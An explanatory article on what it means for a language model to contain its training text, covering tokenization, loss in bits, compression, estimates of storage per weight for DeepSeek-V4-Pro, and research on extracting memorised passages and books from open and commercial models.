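# What it means for a language model to contain human text, and how to compare its capability with a person's

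## What happens to the text a language model is trained on?

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on these models. To build one, a company collects an enormous amount of text, called the training corpus, and uses it to set billions or trillions of numbers inside the program, called parameters or weights. After training, the model consists of these weights, and the program does not use the corpus again. This makes claims that a model has "read the internet", or holds most of what people have written down, harder to interpret than they seem.

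DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in April 2026, is a useful example because the company published the size of both the model and its training corpus. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that the model has 1.6 trillion weights, of which 49 billion are used for any one piece of text, and that the corpus contains more than 32 trillion pieces. In September DeepSeek (2026) announced that it would route requests for V4-Pro to a successor, V4.1-Flash, until a V4.1-Pro is ready, but anyone can still download V4-Pro's weights and study them. The leading closed laboratories (OpenAI, Anthropic and Google) publish neither the number of weights in their current models nor the size of their training corpora.

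### One sentence in training

Before a model can use a sentence such as "The Danube flows into the Black Sea", a small program splits it into tokens, the units in which a model takes in and produces text. A common word is usually one token, while a rarer word may be split into several. For example, "Danube" might become "Dan" and "ube". On average, a token is about three quarters of an English word. V4-Pro has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens.

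At every point in the corpus, the model uses the preceding tokens to compute how probable each token in its vocabulary is as the next one. After "The Danube flows into the", it might give "Black" 25 per cent and "sea" 10 per cent, and divide the rest among all the other tokens, including absurd ones. The text itself supplies the right answer, "Black", so nobody has to label anything. The training software then works out whether slightly raising or lowering each weight involved would have made "Black" more probable, and shifts the weight in that direction.

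The shifts are tiny, and each one reflects many texts besides our sentence. In the V4-Pro run, each adjustment pooled the errors on up to 94.4 million tokens, so the nine or so tokens about the Danube were roughly a ten-millionth of the total. The run processed 33 trillion tokens, which required at least about 350,000 adjustments. The corpus was about as large as the run, so the average text was used once, though developers can repeat some sources and use less of others.

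The sentence therefore slightly changes a great many numbers, and these changes mix with those from every other sentence about rivers, the Black Sea and the verb "flow". If the same words appear in thousands of documents, the changes accumulate, so developers watch for repetition. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) explains that DeepSeek's researchers removed poor machine translations and text written by weaker models from that model's training data. Such text mostly rewords what the corpus already has, and the researchers regard it as a hidden form of duplication.

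### Surprise, measured in bits

Training measures how bad each prediction was with a single number, the loss, which is based on how surprising the actual next token was. If the model gave that token probability *p*, the surprise in bits is log₂(1/*p*). The loss is 1 bit for a token given a probability of one half, 2 bits for one quarter, and 10 bits for 1 in 1,024. A model that assigned equal probability to each of 128,000 tokens would have a loss of about 17 bits every time.

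Here is how four tokens of the Danube sentence might fare early and late in training, with invented probabilities:

| Next token | Early probability | Surprise | Late probability | Surprise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| into | 1/16 | 4 bits | 1/2 | 1 bit |
| the | 1/8 | 3 bits | 1/2 | 1 bit |
| Black | 1/1,024 | 10 bits | 1/4 | 2 bits |
| Sea | 1/128 | 7 bits | nearly 1 | nearly 0 bits |
| **Average** | | **6 bits** | | **about 1 bit** |

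The surprise of a run of tokens is the sum of the surprises of each token, because their probabilities multiply. Early in training, the four tokens have a total surprise of 24 bits, which means the model gave the whole run about one chance in 17 million. Later the total is 4 bits, or one chance in 16. Training lowers the average surprise per token across the corpus.

OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, an essay by its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, reports loss figures of a kind that closed laboratories rarely publish. On OpenAI's internal code, which the company keeps out of training for this purpose, the loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, the basis of the original ChatGPT, and 0.91 for GPT-4. It is now below 0.8. Pachocki does not state the unit, but researchers usually compute loss with natural logarithms. If he did too, the loss fell from about 1.4 bits per token to under 1.2, which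 is equivalent to going from a choice among 2.7 equally likely tokens to a choice among about 2.2. Code is repetitive, so the loss on ordinary prose should be higher. The loss cannot fall to zero because human writing is not fully predictable, and nobody knows how low it can go.

Pachocki also calls the model a compressor, which is mathematically accurate. Standard coding methods can use any good predictor to compress files. A model that averages 1 bit of surprise per token can compress a million tokens into about a million bits. The model is the tool that compresses and decompresses the text, and the compressed text is a separate file, so the term doesn't imply that the model contains the text. OpenAI's figures come from code that the models never trained on, so a low loss on it cannot mean that the code is stored in the weights.

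Companies' losses per token are not directly comparable when their models use different tokenizers. Suppose one tokenizer cuts a 4,000-byte passage into 1,000 tokens and another cuts it into 800. A model with a loss of 2 bits per token using the first and a model with a loss of 2.5 bits per token using the second both have a total loss of 2,000 bits. They predicted the passage equally well, but the second looks worse. Dividing the total loss by the number of bytes gives 0.5 bits per byte for both, and DeepSeek's researchers report their results for V4.1-Flash in that form. They compared it only with their own earlier models, because the test can't be run through the online services that companies use to sell access to their models. Microsoft avoided this problem with its model MAI-2. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Microsoft got permission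 to use OpenAI's test text, already used the same tokenizer as OpenAI, and reported a loss of 0.819.

A lower loss means better prediction and little more. In December 2026, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied to Pachocki by comparing three OpenAI models, as the Chinese technology site IThome (IT之家) reported in *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*. GPT-4o and the later o1 have the same loss, about 0.904, and o3 has a loss of 0.902. On Anthropic's internal index of general ability, the three score 127, 142.5 and 149. The difference in scores comes from what developers do to a model after it has learned to predict text.

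### What remains when training ends

Next-token training on the corpus is only the first stage, which developers call pre-training. DeepSeek then trained more than ten specialist versions of V4-Pro, for mathematics, coding and other fields, partly by rewarding good answers. A single final model then learned to match the specialists' predictions on text that the final model had generated. So a good deal of machine-written text also shaped the finished weights, and not everything in them comes from human writing.

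DeepSeek's download contains the model's weights and some code for running them and for converting messages into tokens. It doesn't include the training corpus or an index to it. A copy of V4-Pro on a computer with no internet connection will still explain where the Danube ends, and it can only do so using its weights. Calculation can partly answer whether 1.6 trillion weights have room to store all the training text.

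The Decoder's *As agentic AI pushes rivals to raise prices and cap usage*, a news article on DeepSeek's release, points out that the company names no datasets or licence sources. DeepSeek's researchers describe the corpus only by type: web pages, code, mathematics, scientific papers and other long documents, in many languages. Outsiders can examine the weights, but they cannot look up whether a given book was in the corpus.

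Most people use a model through a chatbot, whose answers can draw on the context window as well as the model's weights. The context window is the text the model can take into account at one moment, including the user's question, the conversation so far, and any pasted documents. V4-Pro's window holds a million tokens, which ETV Bharat's *DeepSeek Launched V4 Flash And V4 Pro LLMs* (2026) puts at about 750,000 words. That is the length of several long novels, but only about one part in 33 million of what the model processed in training. Text in the window does not change the weights, so the model is the same after the conversation as it was before.

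The third possible source is a search tool. The software around the model fetches a web page and puts its text into the context window for the model to use in its answer. DeepSeek's own chatbot works this way. The model judges whether a question calls for a search, and in its more deliberate modes it can search several times before answering. If the chatbot then quotes a paragraph from an obscure memoir, it may be copying from a page it just fetched, in which case the quotation doesn't show that the memoir is in the weights. To find out what the weights contain, a tester has to switch search off and keep the text in question out of the prompt.

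*The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025), a set of tests of factual accuracy, separates these sources. In one part the model must answer from its weights, in another it is given a document, and in another it has a search tool. On the weights-only part, V4-Pro scored 62.6 after pre-training. The smaller V4-Flash, with 284 billion weights, scored 33.9, although it was trained on nearly as much text (32 trillion tokens against 33 trillion). DeepSeek's researchers expected such a gap, since a larger model retains more.

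The amount of text a model has processed is a poor guide to how much of it the model can produce on request. V4.1-Flash, which has 552 billion weights in its main network, trained on 45 trillion tokens, some of them from images. It scored 42.3 on SimpleQA Verified, a test of short factual questions, compared with 30.1 for V4-Flash and 55.2 for V4-Pro. The models also differ in design, so this is not a controlled comparison.

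### Running the model

Running a finished model to get output is called inference. The model computes probabilities for the next token. The software then picks a token and adds it to the window, and the cycle repeats. A 300-word reply takes about 400 rounds.

V4-Pro uses 49 billion of its 1.6 trillion weights in each round, or about 3 per cent. Each of its 61 layers has 384 blocks of weights, called experts. For each token, a selection step picks six of these experts, and the layer also uses one block that is the same for every token. The other 97 per cent of the weights still have to be in memory, because the model may need them for the next token.

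The usual unit for this work is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. A common rule of thumb is two FLOP per token for each weight in use, a multiplication and an addition, so V4-Pro needs roughly 100 billion FLOP for each token, and more when the window is very full. Training takes about three times as many per token, because the software must also work out how to adjust the weights. For 33 trillion tokens, that comes to about 10²⁵ FLOP. According to IThome, Kaplan disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP, which is the closest to a comparable figure from a closed laboratory. FLOP/s is a rate, the number of these operations a machine does in a second. The two are easy to confuse, which can badly distort a comparison between a computer and a brain.

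Many current models can also generate text for themselves before they answer, which developers call thinking. The model produces these working notes by ordinary inference, one token after another, and they take time and computation in proportion to their length. V4-Pro can run with no thinking, a good deal of it, or as much as it can use. On Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard expert questions, DeepSeek's researchers measured 7.7 per cent correct without thinking and 37.7 per cent at the maximum. With web search and a programming tool added, the score was 48.2 per cent, though the test does not separate what the model looked up from what it calculated. On problems from a February 2026 mathematics competition, thinking raised the score from 31.7 to 95.2 per cent.

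All of these scores come from one set of weights. Thinking even helps with plain facts, raising V4-Pro's score on SimpleQA Verified from 45.0 to 57.9 per cent. So a wrong answer given without thinking does not prove that the fact is missing from the weights. A figure for the model's speed is also incomplete without the amount of thinking the answer took.

People often make two claims about language models, sometimes together. The first is that a model contains what people have written. This could mean that the texts can be extracted from the model, that the facts in them can be, or only that the weights would be different if the texts had never existed. The last is true of any text that changed a weight. The second claim is that a model thinks faster than people do. A model's tokens per second are easy to count, but people do not think in tokens, so it is not obvious what human measure to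 compare them with.

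## Could the weights hold the whole corpus?

DeepSeek's researchers trained V4-Pro on 33 trillion tokens. An English token averages about four characters, and a computer normally stores an English character in one byte, so the corpus would fill about 132 terabytes. The weights fill less than one terabyte. The difference in size alone doesn't rule out a copy, because text compresses well. Whether the weights could hold the corpus depends on how much information the text carries beyond what a good predictor could guess, and on how much information a weight can store.

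### How much information English carries

Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, estimated the first quantity in 1951 with a guessing game. A person guessed a passage letter by letter, trying again after each mistake, and Shannon counted the guesses. Most letters took only one. Hardly anyone needs a second try after "The Danube flows into the Bl", for example. Shannon used the counts for people who knew the preceding 100 letters to calculate that printed English carries between about 0.6 and 1.3 bits per letter, ignoring capitals and punctuation. Since a computer normally uses eight bits for each letter, English should shrink to between a sixth and a thirteenth of its usual size. One bit per character is a round figure within Shannon's range.

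In *Language Modeling Is Compression*, Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2023) used Llama 2, a Meta model with 7 billion weights, to compress a gigabyte of English Wikipedia to 8.9 per cent of its original size, or about 0.7 bits per character. The common compression program gzip reduced it only to 32.3 per cent. Llama 2 had probably trained on Wikipedia, so it may have compressed this text a little better than text it had not seen.

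### A predictor and a remainder

Such results rely on arithmetic coding, a method that dates from the 1970s. The coder starts with all the numbers between 0 and 1 and divides them among the possible next tokens, giving each a share equal to its probability. It keeps the share of the token that comes next, then divides that share in the same way for the following token.

In the Danube example, late in training, "into" had a probability of one half, so the coder might keep the range from 0 to 0.5. "The" also had a probability of one half, so the coder might narrow the range to 0.25 to 0.5. "Black" had a probability of one quarter, which might leave 0.25 to 0.3125, and "Sea" was so nearly certain that the range hardly changes. The compressed message is 0100, a binary number that picks out this range. It is four bits long, the same as the total surprise. For a text of any length, the code is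 at most a bit or two longer than the total surprise.

To recover the text, a decoder runs the same model, computes the same probabilities and checks which share the number falls in. The decoder needs both the model and 0100, because the model alone gives only probabilities for what the text might be. Good compression therefore doesn't show that the model stores a copy of the text.

A model's ability to compress data doesn't show that its weights contain that data. Delétang and colleagues found that Chinchilla, a DeepMind model with 70 billion weights trained mainly on text, compressed fragments of photographs to 43.4 per cent of their size and recorded speech to 16.4 per cent. PNG and FLAC, formats designed for images and sound, reached 58.5 and 30.3 per cent.

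These percentages leave out the size of the model. Llama 2's weights take up 14 gigabytes at two bytes each, so the weights and compressed text for one gigabyte of Wikipedia together take up about 14 times as much space as the original. A corpus like V4-Pro's, compressed to one bit per character, would fill about 16.5 terabytes, roughly 20 times as much as V4-Pro's weights. Recovering the exact corpus would require both the weights and the compressed text. The important question is how much of the compressed text training can move into the weights.

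### Measuring what a weight can store

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, set out to measure this. They first had to separate storage from skill. A model that answers "What is 2¹⁰⁰?" with the correct 31 digits may have stored the line during training, or it may be able to multiply. They therefore compared each trained model with a reference model that captures the general patterns in the data. For a text *x*, they defined:

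unintended memorisation = *H*(*x* | reference) − *H*(*x* | reference and trained model)

Here *H* is the length in bits of the shortest description of *x*, given whatever stands after the bar. No procedure can find the shortest description in general, so they used the models' surprise instead. The first term is the reference model's surprise at *x*. The second is the surprise of whichever model predicts *x* better. If the reference model's surprise at a passage is 200 bits and the trained model's is 120, the trained model has memorised 80 bits. If the trained model's surprise is 210, it has memorised none. The rest of what the trained model holds about *x* counts as generalisation:

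generalisation = [*H*(*x*) − *H*(*x* | trained model)] − unintended memorisation

A reference model that can multiply also predicts the 31 digits, so they add nothing to the memorisation count.

To find the maximum, Morris and colleagues trained small models, with between 100,000 and 20 million weights, on ever larger sets of random strings. Such strings have no patterns to generalise from, so any drop in surprise must come from storage. Each string had 64 tokens drawn independently from a vocabulary of 2,048, so each token was worth exactly 11 bits and each string 704 bits. The models memorised small sets completely, but with larger sets the total memorised levelled off at an amount roughly proportional to the number of weights. One model with 6.9 million weights stopped at about 25 million bits, the equivalent of some 36,000 strings.

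The models stored about 3.6 bits per weight on average, with individual designs ranging from 2.9 to 3.9. These runs used 16-bit weights. Repeating them with 32-bit weights raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83, so most of the extra bits stored nothing about the data. These figures are lower bounds, because ordinary training may not use the weights as efficiently as possible.

The team then switched to deduplicated web text. Memorisation again rose until the model was full, then fell as patterns useful for many passages replaced information about particular ones. Predictions of new text got worse as the training set approached the model's capacity and improved rapidly once the set exceeded it. Morris and colleagues suggest that a model without room to store passages separately has to share information among them, and that this shared information also applies to new text.

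The researchers also gave the models the first half of training passages to complete. Models trained on very small datasets completed all of them. Models trained on the largest datasets completed training passages about as often as passages they had never seen, which suggests that their completions came from good prediction rather than storage.

Those are averages, and storage was very uneven. In a model with 20 million weights, trained on more text than it could hold, the passages with the rarest words tended to be the most memorised. Of the 20 passages richest in rare words, nearly all were in Japanese, Chinese, Hebrew or Greek, although the collection was mostly English. The model could reproduce one Japanese passage in full when given only its first token.

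### Storing facts instead of wording

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, arrived at a lower number, 2 bits per weight, by counting the facts a model learned about invented people instead. They invented up to 20 million people, gave each a random birth date, birthplace, university, subject, employer and pronoun, and trained models on short biographies. A birth date with 67,200 possible values carries 16 bits. The six details total 47.6 bits per person, and the name adds a few more. Ten million people therefore take about 516 million bits, which would need about 258 million weights at 2 bits per weight.

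Only the facts count towards this total. When a biography mentions the "mentorship and guidance" someone received at a university, the total includes the university but not the phrase, even though learning to predict the phrase uses some of the same weights. In the random strings, every token counted. The biographies also came in many different wordings, and the models had to be able to use the facts they stored. After training on questions and answers about half of the people, they could answer questions about the other half.

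So 3.6 bits per weight measures room for exact sequences, and 2 bits per weight measures room for facts in a usable form. The two can't be added together, since both use the same weights. A model can therefore have room for the facts in a library but not for its exact text. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that English Wikipedia and all English textbooks contain fewer than 14 billion bits of facts, which a well-trained model with 7 billion weights could hold. At the same rate, V4-Pro would have room for over 200 times as much.

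The 2-bit figure also depends on repetition. It held when each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, but fell to 1 bit when each appeared 100 times. When seven eighths of the training text consisted of biographies of other people, each appearing less than once on average, storage of the useful facts fell by a further factor of 20. Marking the useful biographies with a special token, much as a web address marks a Wikipedia page, reduced that loss to a factor of two.

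### The sum for V4-Pro

At 3.6 bits each, 1.6 trillion weights could store 5.76 trillion bits, or 0.72 terabytes. The corpus comes to 16.5 terabytes at one bit per character, so the weights could hold about 4.4 per cent of it. Spread evenly across the corpus, that capacity would be 0.17 of the roughly four bits in each token.

Every input to this sum is uncertain. The table changes one at a time.

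| Assumption | Room in the weights | Compressed corpus | Share that fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.6 bits per weight, 4 characters per token, 1 bit per character | 0.72 TB | 16.5 TB | 4.4% |
| 0.6 bits per character (Shannon's lower figure) | 0.72 TB | 9.9 TB | 7.3% |
| 1.3 bits per character (Shannon's upper figure) | 0.72 TB | 21.5 TB | 3.4% |
| 3 characters per token | 0.72 TB | 12.4 TB | 5.8% |
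| 5 characters per token | 0.72 TB | 20.6 TB | 3.5% |
| 2.8 bits per weight (a loss for using experts) | 0.56 TB | 16.5 TB | 3.4% |
| 1.26 bits per weight (a loss for rounding weights to 4 bits) | 0.25 TB | 16.5 TB | 1.5% |
| 4 bits per weight (the most a 4-bit number can hold) | 0.80 TB | 16.5 TB | 4.8% |

The last three rows come from the design of V4-Pro, a mixture-of-experts model. Allen-Zhu and Li found that such models stored about 1.3 times less per weight than ordinary ones. They also found that rounding a finished model's weights to 8 bits didn't reduce how much it stored, but rounding them to 4 bits cut the amount from 2 bits per weight to 0.7. The table applies the same proportional losses to the figure of 3.6.

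According to *DeepSeek-V4*, the model stores its expert weights as 4-bit numbers, and the published counts imply that these make up about 98 per cent of its weights. DeepSeek's researchers applied the rounding during the later stages of training so that the model could adjust. Allen-Zhu and Li had suggested this as a way to limit the loss, so the real loss is probably smaller than the table shows.

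The 4-bit format also sets a limit that needs no experiment, because a file of about 0.8 terabytes cannot hold more than 0.8 terabytes of information. Even with the most generous value for every assumption in the table (4 bits per weight, 3 characters per token and 0.6 bits per character), only 11 per cent of the corpus fits. Code is more predictable than prose, and duplicate documents add length without adding information, so both would raise the share. If half the corpus repeated the other half, the basic figure would double to about 9 per cent. For the whole corpus to fit, about 96 per cent of it would have to be repetition, and developers work hard to remove repetition. The calculation also overstates the share that fits because it leaves no room for grammar, arithmetic or programming, although compressing the corpus to one bit per character would require knowledge of that kind.

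V4-Pro cannot contain its whole corpus, but 4.4 per cent of such a corpus is still an enormous amount of text. At one bit per character, 0.72 terabytes would hold about a trillion words, or roughly ten million books of 100,000 words. English Wikipedia, with about 4.5 billion words, would take up less than half of one per cent of that space. Limited capacity therefore doesn't rule out that the model holds any particular book, and only tests on that book can show how much of it the model can reproduce.

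### Do small experiments apply to a model this large?

Morris and colleagues measured capacity only in models with up to 20 million weights, and V4-Pro has 80,000 times as many. They also trained models with up to 1.5 billion weights, but only to test whether an outsider could tell which texts had been in the training set. Allen-Zhu and Li's main results cover models with up to half a billion weights. The relation between weights and storage was steady across the sizes that both teams tried, which is encouraging, but V4-Pro is far larger than any of those models.

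The number of bits per weight also varies with the task. Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, adapted the random-data method to small models that had to memorise a single random answer for each short input. They measured about 0.785 bits per weight. Their models had a different design and training routine, so the result doesn't contradict the figure of 3.6, but it does show that 3.6 doesn't hold for every model and task.

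Repetition is a more serious difference. The random-string models made about 250 passes through a set of 8 million strings, and one of them still stored only a little over half as much as it did with smaller sets. V4-Pro processed its texts once on average. So 4.4 per cent is better read as a ceiling that training is unlikely to reach for ordinary text. Passages that recur across thousands of web pages are much more likely to be stored.

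Evidence from full-sized models is less direct. In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026), Bojie Li, chief scientist of the start-up Pine AI, tried to infer the size of closed models from how many obscure facts they know. Reasoning can't produce the year a little-known museum opened, so a model that reliably gives such years must have stored them. Li put together 1,400 questions in seven levels of obscurity, the harder ones mostly about minor institutions, places and computer scientists. The paper first appeared in April 2026, and the revised version compares scores with size for 93 open models, from 135 million weights up to V4-Pro.

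Each tenfold increase in size adds about 16 percentage points to the score, and size accounts for 91 per cent of the variation between models. Among mixture-of-experts models, the total number of weights accounts for 67 per cent of the variation, while the number used for each token accounts for only 41 per cent. This supports counting all 1.6 trillion of V4-Pro's weights in the calculation above, rather than the 49 billion it uses for each token.

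Li also found that newer open models knew no more of these facts than older ones of the same size, although their scores on reasoning tests had risen steeply. If better training could keep increasing the number of facts a model of a given size holds, scores on these facts should have risen too. The results are consistent with size limiting how many facts a model can hold. They don't give a number of bits per weight, because nobody knows how many facts of each kind a model holds beyond those tested.

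The method is much less reliable for estimating the size of closed models. The first version estimated that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 has 9.7 trillion weights. Sturb and LawrenceC (2026), in *Sanity checking Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, reran the analysis and found that the code raised negative scores to zero, although the original paper stated the opposite. This inflated the scores of small models, which guess wrongly more often. About 9 per cent of the questions were also ambiguous or had wrong answers, for instance because several researchers shared a name. Fixing both problems lowered the estimate to about 1.5 trillion, a figure that Sturb and LawrenceC themselves don't trust. The finding that newer models hold no more factual knowledge than older models of the same size held up in all their checks.

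Li replied that an AI agent had generated the paper and its code in about four days, and conceded that the method could not yet reliably estimate the size of closed models. The revision drops the penalty for wrong answers, removes 89 questions and estimates GPT-5.5 at 4.7 trillion weights, with a 90 per cent range from 1.5 to 15.1 trillion. The method calibrates the top of its scale with only a couple of open models above a trillion weights. Refusals also distort the results, because a model that declines to answer gets the same score as one that doesn't know. The estimate for Claude Opus 4.8 is 236 billion weights, far below those for its predecessors, which Li attributes to the model's caution in answering rather than its size.

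Such distortions can be large. With the same weights, V4-Pro scored 17.3 points higher when it was allowed to think before answering. On Li's scale, that gain is equivalent to making a model about twelve times larger.

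## How much of the text can be recovered word for word?

Researchers test whether a model has kept a particular text by trying to make the model reproduce it, which they call extraction. They usually take 100 consecutive tokens from a text in the training corpus, give the model the first 50, and check whether it continues with exactly the next 50 (about 38 words). At each step the software picks the most probable token, so the same prompt always leads to the same continuation. Most of these tests use models that have only been pre-trained, because they continue a text, while a chatbot tends to reply to it.

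Shorter targets would overstate memorisation, because a model can complete "The Danube flows into the" without having memorised any particular document. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, measured this overstatement in OLMo 2 32B, an open model whose training corpus is public. They compared 5,000 Wikipedia passages from the corpus with 5,000 from articles dated after the corpus ends. With ten-token targets, the model completed 7.5 per cent of the passages from the corpus and about 1.8 per cent of the new ones, so roughly a quarter of the apparent recall could be ordinary prediction. With 50-token targets, the rates were 0.74 and 0.04 per cent. The 0.04 per cent comes from a single match, with text that turned out to be in the corpus.

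### How likely is the exact passage?

The yes-or-no test can miss a passage because of one token. *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from Pythia 12B, an open model with 12 billion weights. The model got the first 36 tokens of the target right, but ranked the correct 37th token only second most probable. The software picked the top-ranked token instead, and the text then diverged from the original. But chatbots usually choose tokens at random according to their probabilities, and with that method the model produces the whole passage 16.2 per cent of the time.

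Hayes and colleagues therefore calculate the probability of the exact continuation, which is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

*p* = *p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*₅₀

This takes no repeated trials. The tester runs the known text through the model once and reads off the probability of each correct token. If every token has a probability of 90 per cent, the passage has a probability of 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5 per cent. To have a chance *q* of seeing the passage at least once, a tester needs this many tries:

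*n* = log(1 − *q*) / log(1 − *p*)

For a 95 per cent chance of seeing a passage whose probability is 0.5 per cent, that is about 600 tries.

A probability of half a per cent is very high for 50 exact tokens. It corresponds to fewer than 8 bits of surprise for the whole passage. At the rate of four bits per token used above for ordinary text, the passage would have 200 bits of surprise, and its probability would be about 1 in 10⁶⁰.

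Even a small chance of recovering each passage adds up over a whole book. A novel of 100,000 words has about 133,000 tokens, or 2,667 passages of 50 tokens each. Suppose a model has a 0.1 per cent chance of reproducing each passage word for word when prompted with the book's preceding text. Trying each passage once then recovers two or three on average, with a 93 per cent chance of recovering at least one. Trying each a thousand times recovers about 63 per cent of them. But the tester needs a copy of the book to write the prompts and to tell the right answers from the wrong ones.

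Producing the whole book in one go is far harder, because the model has to get every passage right in succession. If each passage had a 50 per cent chance of being correct, the probability of a perfect copy would be about 1 in 10⁸⁰³. At 99 per cent, it would still be only about 1 in 440 billion.

### Size, repetition and the length of the prompt

*Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2020) showed that GPT-2, an OpenAI model with 1.5 billion weights, could reproduce some of its training text word for word. Many researchers had assumed that a model trained on a huge, deduplicated corpus would hardly memorise individual documents. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues generated a large amount of text with GPT-2 and picked out 1,800 samples that looked suspiciously predictable. With OpenAI's help, they confirmed that more than 600 were exact copies of training text. Some contained people's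 names, phone numbers and email addresses, and some of the copied text had appeared in only one document.

Six hundred samples from 40 gigabytes of text give little indication of how much a model has memorised overall. Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, got a better estimate by prompting models with their own training text. They used the GPT-Neo family, with 125 million to 6 billion weights, all trained on the Pile, a public collection of text. For most of the tests they chose a sample with many repeated passages. In that sample, a model ten times larger completed 19 percentage points more of the passages, and the models were more likely to complete passages that occurred more often in the Pile. Longer prompts also helped, with the largest model completing 33 per cent of the passages after a 50-token prompt and 65 per cent after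 450 tokens.

Better prediction alone doesn't explain these results. GPT-2, trained on different text, completed only about 6 per cent of the same passages, compared with 40 per cent for a GPT-Neo model of similar size. The passages GPT-2 completed were mostly number sequences and stock phrases. Using a random sample of the Pile, without the extra repeated passages, Carlini and colleagues estimated that the largest model could reproduce at least 1 per cent of the collection.

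A larger model can reproduce less text than a smaller one if their training data differs. A 66-billion-weight model from Meta's OPT family, trained on a deduplicated collection that overlapped with the Pile, reproduced a smaller share of the Pile than the smallest GPT-Neo did. Carlini and colleagues couldn't tell whether careful cleaning or the change of sources was responsible. A more controlled comparison used models of the same size trained on the same web text, with and without deduplication. Among passages that originally occurred fewer than 35 times, deduplication cut the share memorised from 3.6 to 1.2 per cent. It made no difference for passages repeated more than about 100 times, perhaps because it always misses some near-copies.

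*Memorization Dynamics of Fill-in-the-Middle Pretraining* (2026) reports that a model with 3 billion weights could reproduce book excerpts only after a fair amount of repetition, and that further repetitions helped less and less.

### Two hundred books

These averages cover millions of unrelated passages. In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) instead tested 14 models on 200 individual books from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000 that several developers are known to have used for training. They drew half of the books at random and chose the rest, including bestsellers, obscure works and books by authors suing Meta.

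They ran the 50-token test on each book, starting at every tenth character. They counted a passage as extracted if its exact continuation had a probability of at least 0.1 per cent, which requires an average of about 87 per cent per token. A book's score is the share of its text that falls inside at least one extracted passage.

Even for Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, which had memorised more than any other model in the study, most books scored below 2 per cent. Yet it scored 96.3 per cent on *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* and had memorised nearly all of George Orwell's *1984*. The next table gives the share of two books that three models could reproduce at stricter thresholds. *Sandman Slim* is a fantasy novel by Richard Kadrey, one of the authors suing Meta.

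| Model | Book | Probability at least 1% | At least 10% | At least 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Harry Potter* | 90.9% | 75.4% | 43.3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.4% | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Harry Potter* | 25.5% | 15.0% | 4.4% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.3% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Pythia 12B | *Harry Potter* | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Pythia 12B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.3% |

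All three models were trained on Books3, so having a book in the corpus isn't enough for a model to memorise much of it. Being large isn't enough either. Llama 3.1 70B scored 49.1 per cent on Paulo Coelho's *The Alchemist*, while two models of similar size, DeepSeek's V1 67B and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 72B, scored 3.9 and 5.8 per cent. Within the Llama family, newer models generally memorised more than older ones of the same size.

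Cooper and colleagues also got Llama 3.1 70B to write out *Harry Potter* from the first few words of its opening line. The result scored 0.992 for similarity to the original, where 1 is a perfect match. The compounding calculation doesn't apply here because it assumes that the software draws tokens at random. The researchers instead used beam search, which extends several candidate continuations at once and keeps the most probable ones. A passage with a probability of 50 per cent is then chosen nearly every time, because the alternatives split the other 50 per cent between them. The researchers had to supply the chapter headings, since the model tended to stop at the end of a chapter, and they call the book an extreme case.

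They also checked that the method doesn't report memorisation where there can't be any. In a novel published after Llama's training, they found nothing above the threshold except the copyright notice and popular quotations. They ran another check on Phi 4, a Microsoft model that had not been trained on whole copyrighted books. From Ta-Nehisi Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power*, it could reproduce only famous quotations, including lines from the King James Bible and a 2004 speech by Barack Obama. Those lines appear on many websites, so a model can memorise them without training on the book.

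### Popular books

If copies elsewhere help a model to memorise a book, popular books should be easier to recover. Ma, Domingo and colleagues tested this in *Memorization* (2025) with 32 books from Project Gutenberg, an online library of mostly out-of-copyright works. They prompted a version of Llama 3.1 70B with 500 tokens at a time and compared the next 30 tokens it generated with the original. They measured popularity by the number of ratings on the book site Goodreads.

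The correlation between ratings and recovery was 0.5. The model reproduced *The Communist Manifesto* and *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland* almost perfectly, with typical similarity scores of 0.95 and 0.91 out of 1. Books that Project Gutenberg added after the model's training data ended scored very low. The slightly older Llama 3 70B generated a close copy of the whole of *Alice* from only its first 500 tokens.

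*Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) reports a stronger correlation, 0.70, across 81 copyrighted books. But its measure counts matches as short as five words, and the OLMo results suggest that a model can produce many matches of that length without having memorized the book. Ratings are also only a proxy for the number of copies in the corpus, which outsiders usually can't count. Popularity can't explain why Llama held about ten times as much of *The Alchemist* as its rivals, since the book's popularity is the same for every model. Developers' choices about what to include, repeat and filter must account for much of that gap.

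### Commercial models

Most tests so far have used models that anyone can download. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tested commercial ones in August and September 2025. They gave each model the opening of a book, asked it to continue word for word, and kept asking for more. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro produced 76.8 per cent of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* and xAI's Grok 3 produced 70.3 per cent. These percentages count only near-exact stretches of at least 100 words, in the right order. Gemini's longest stretch was 9,070 words.

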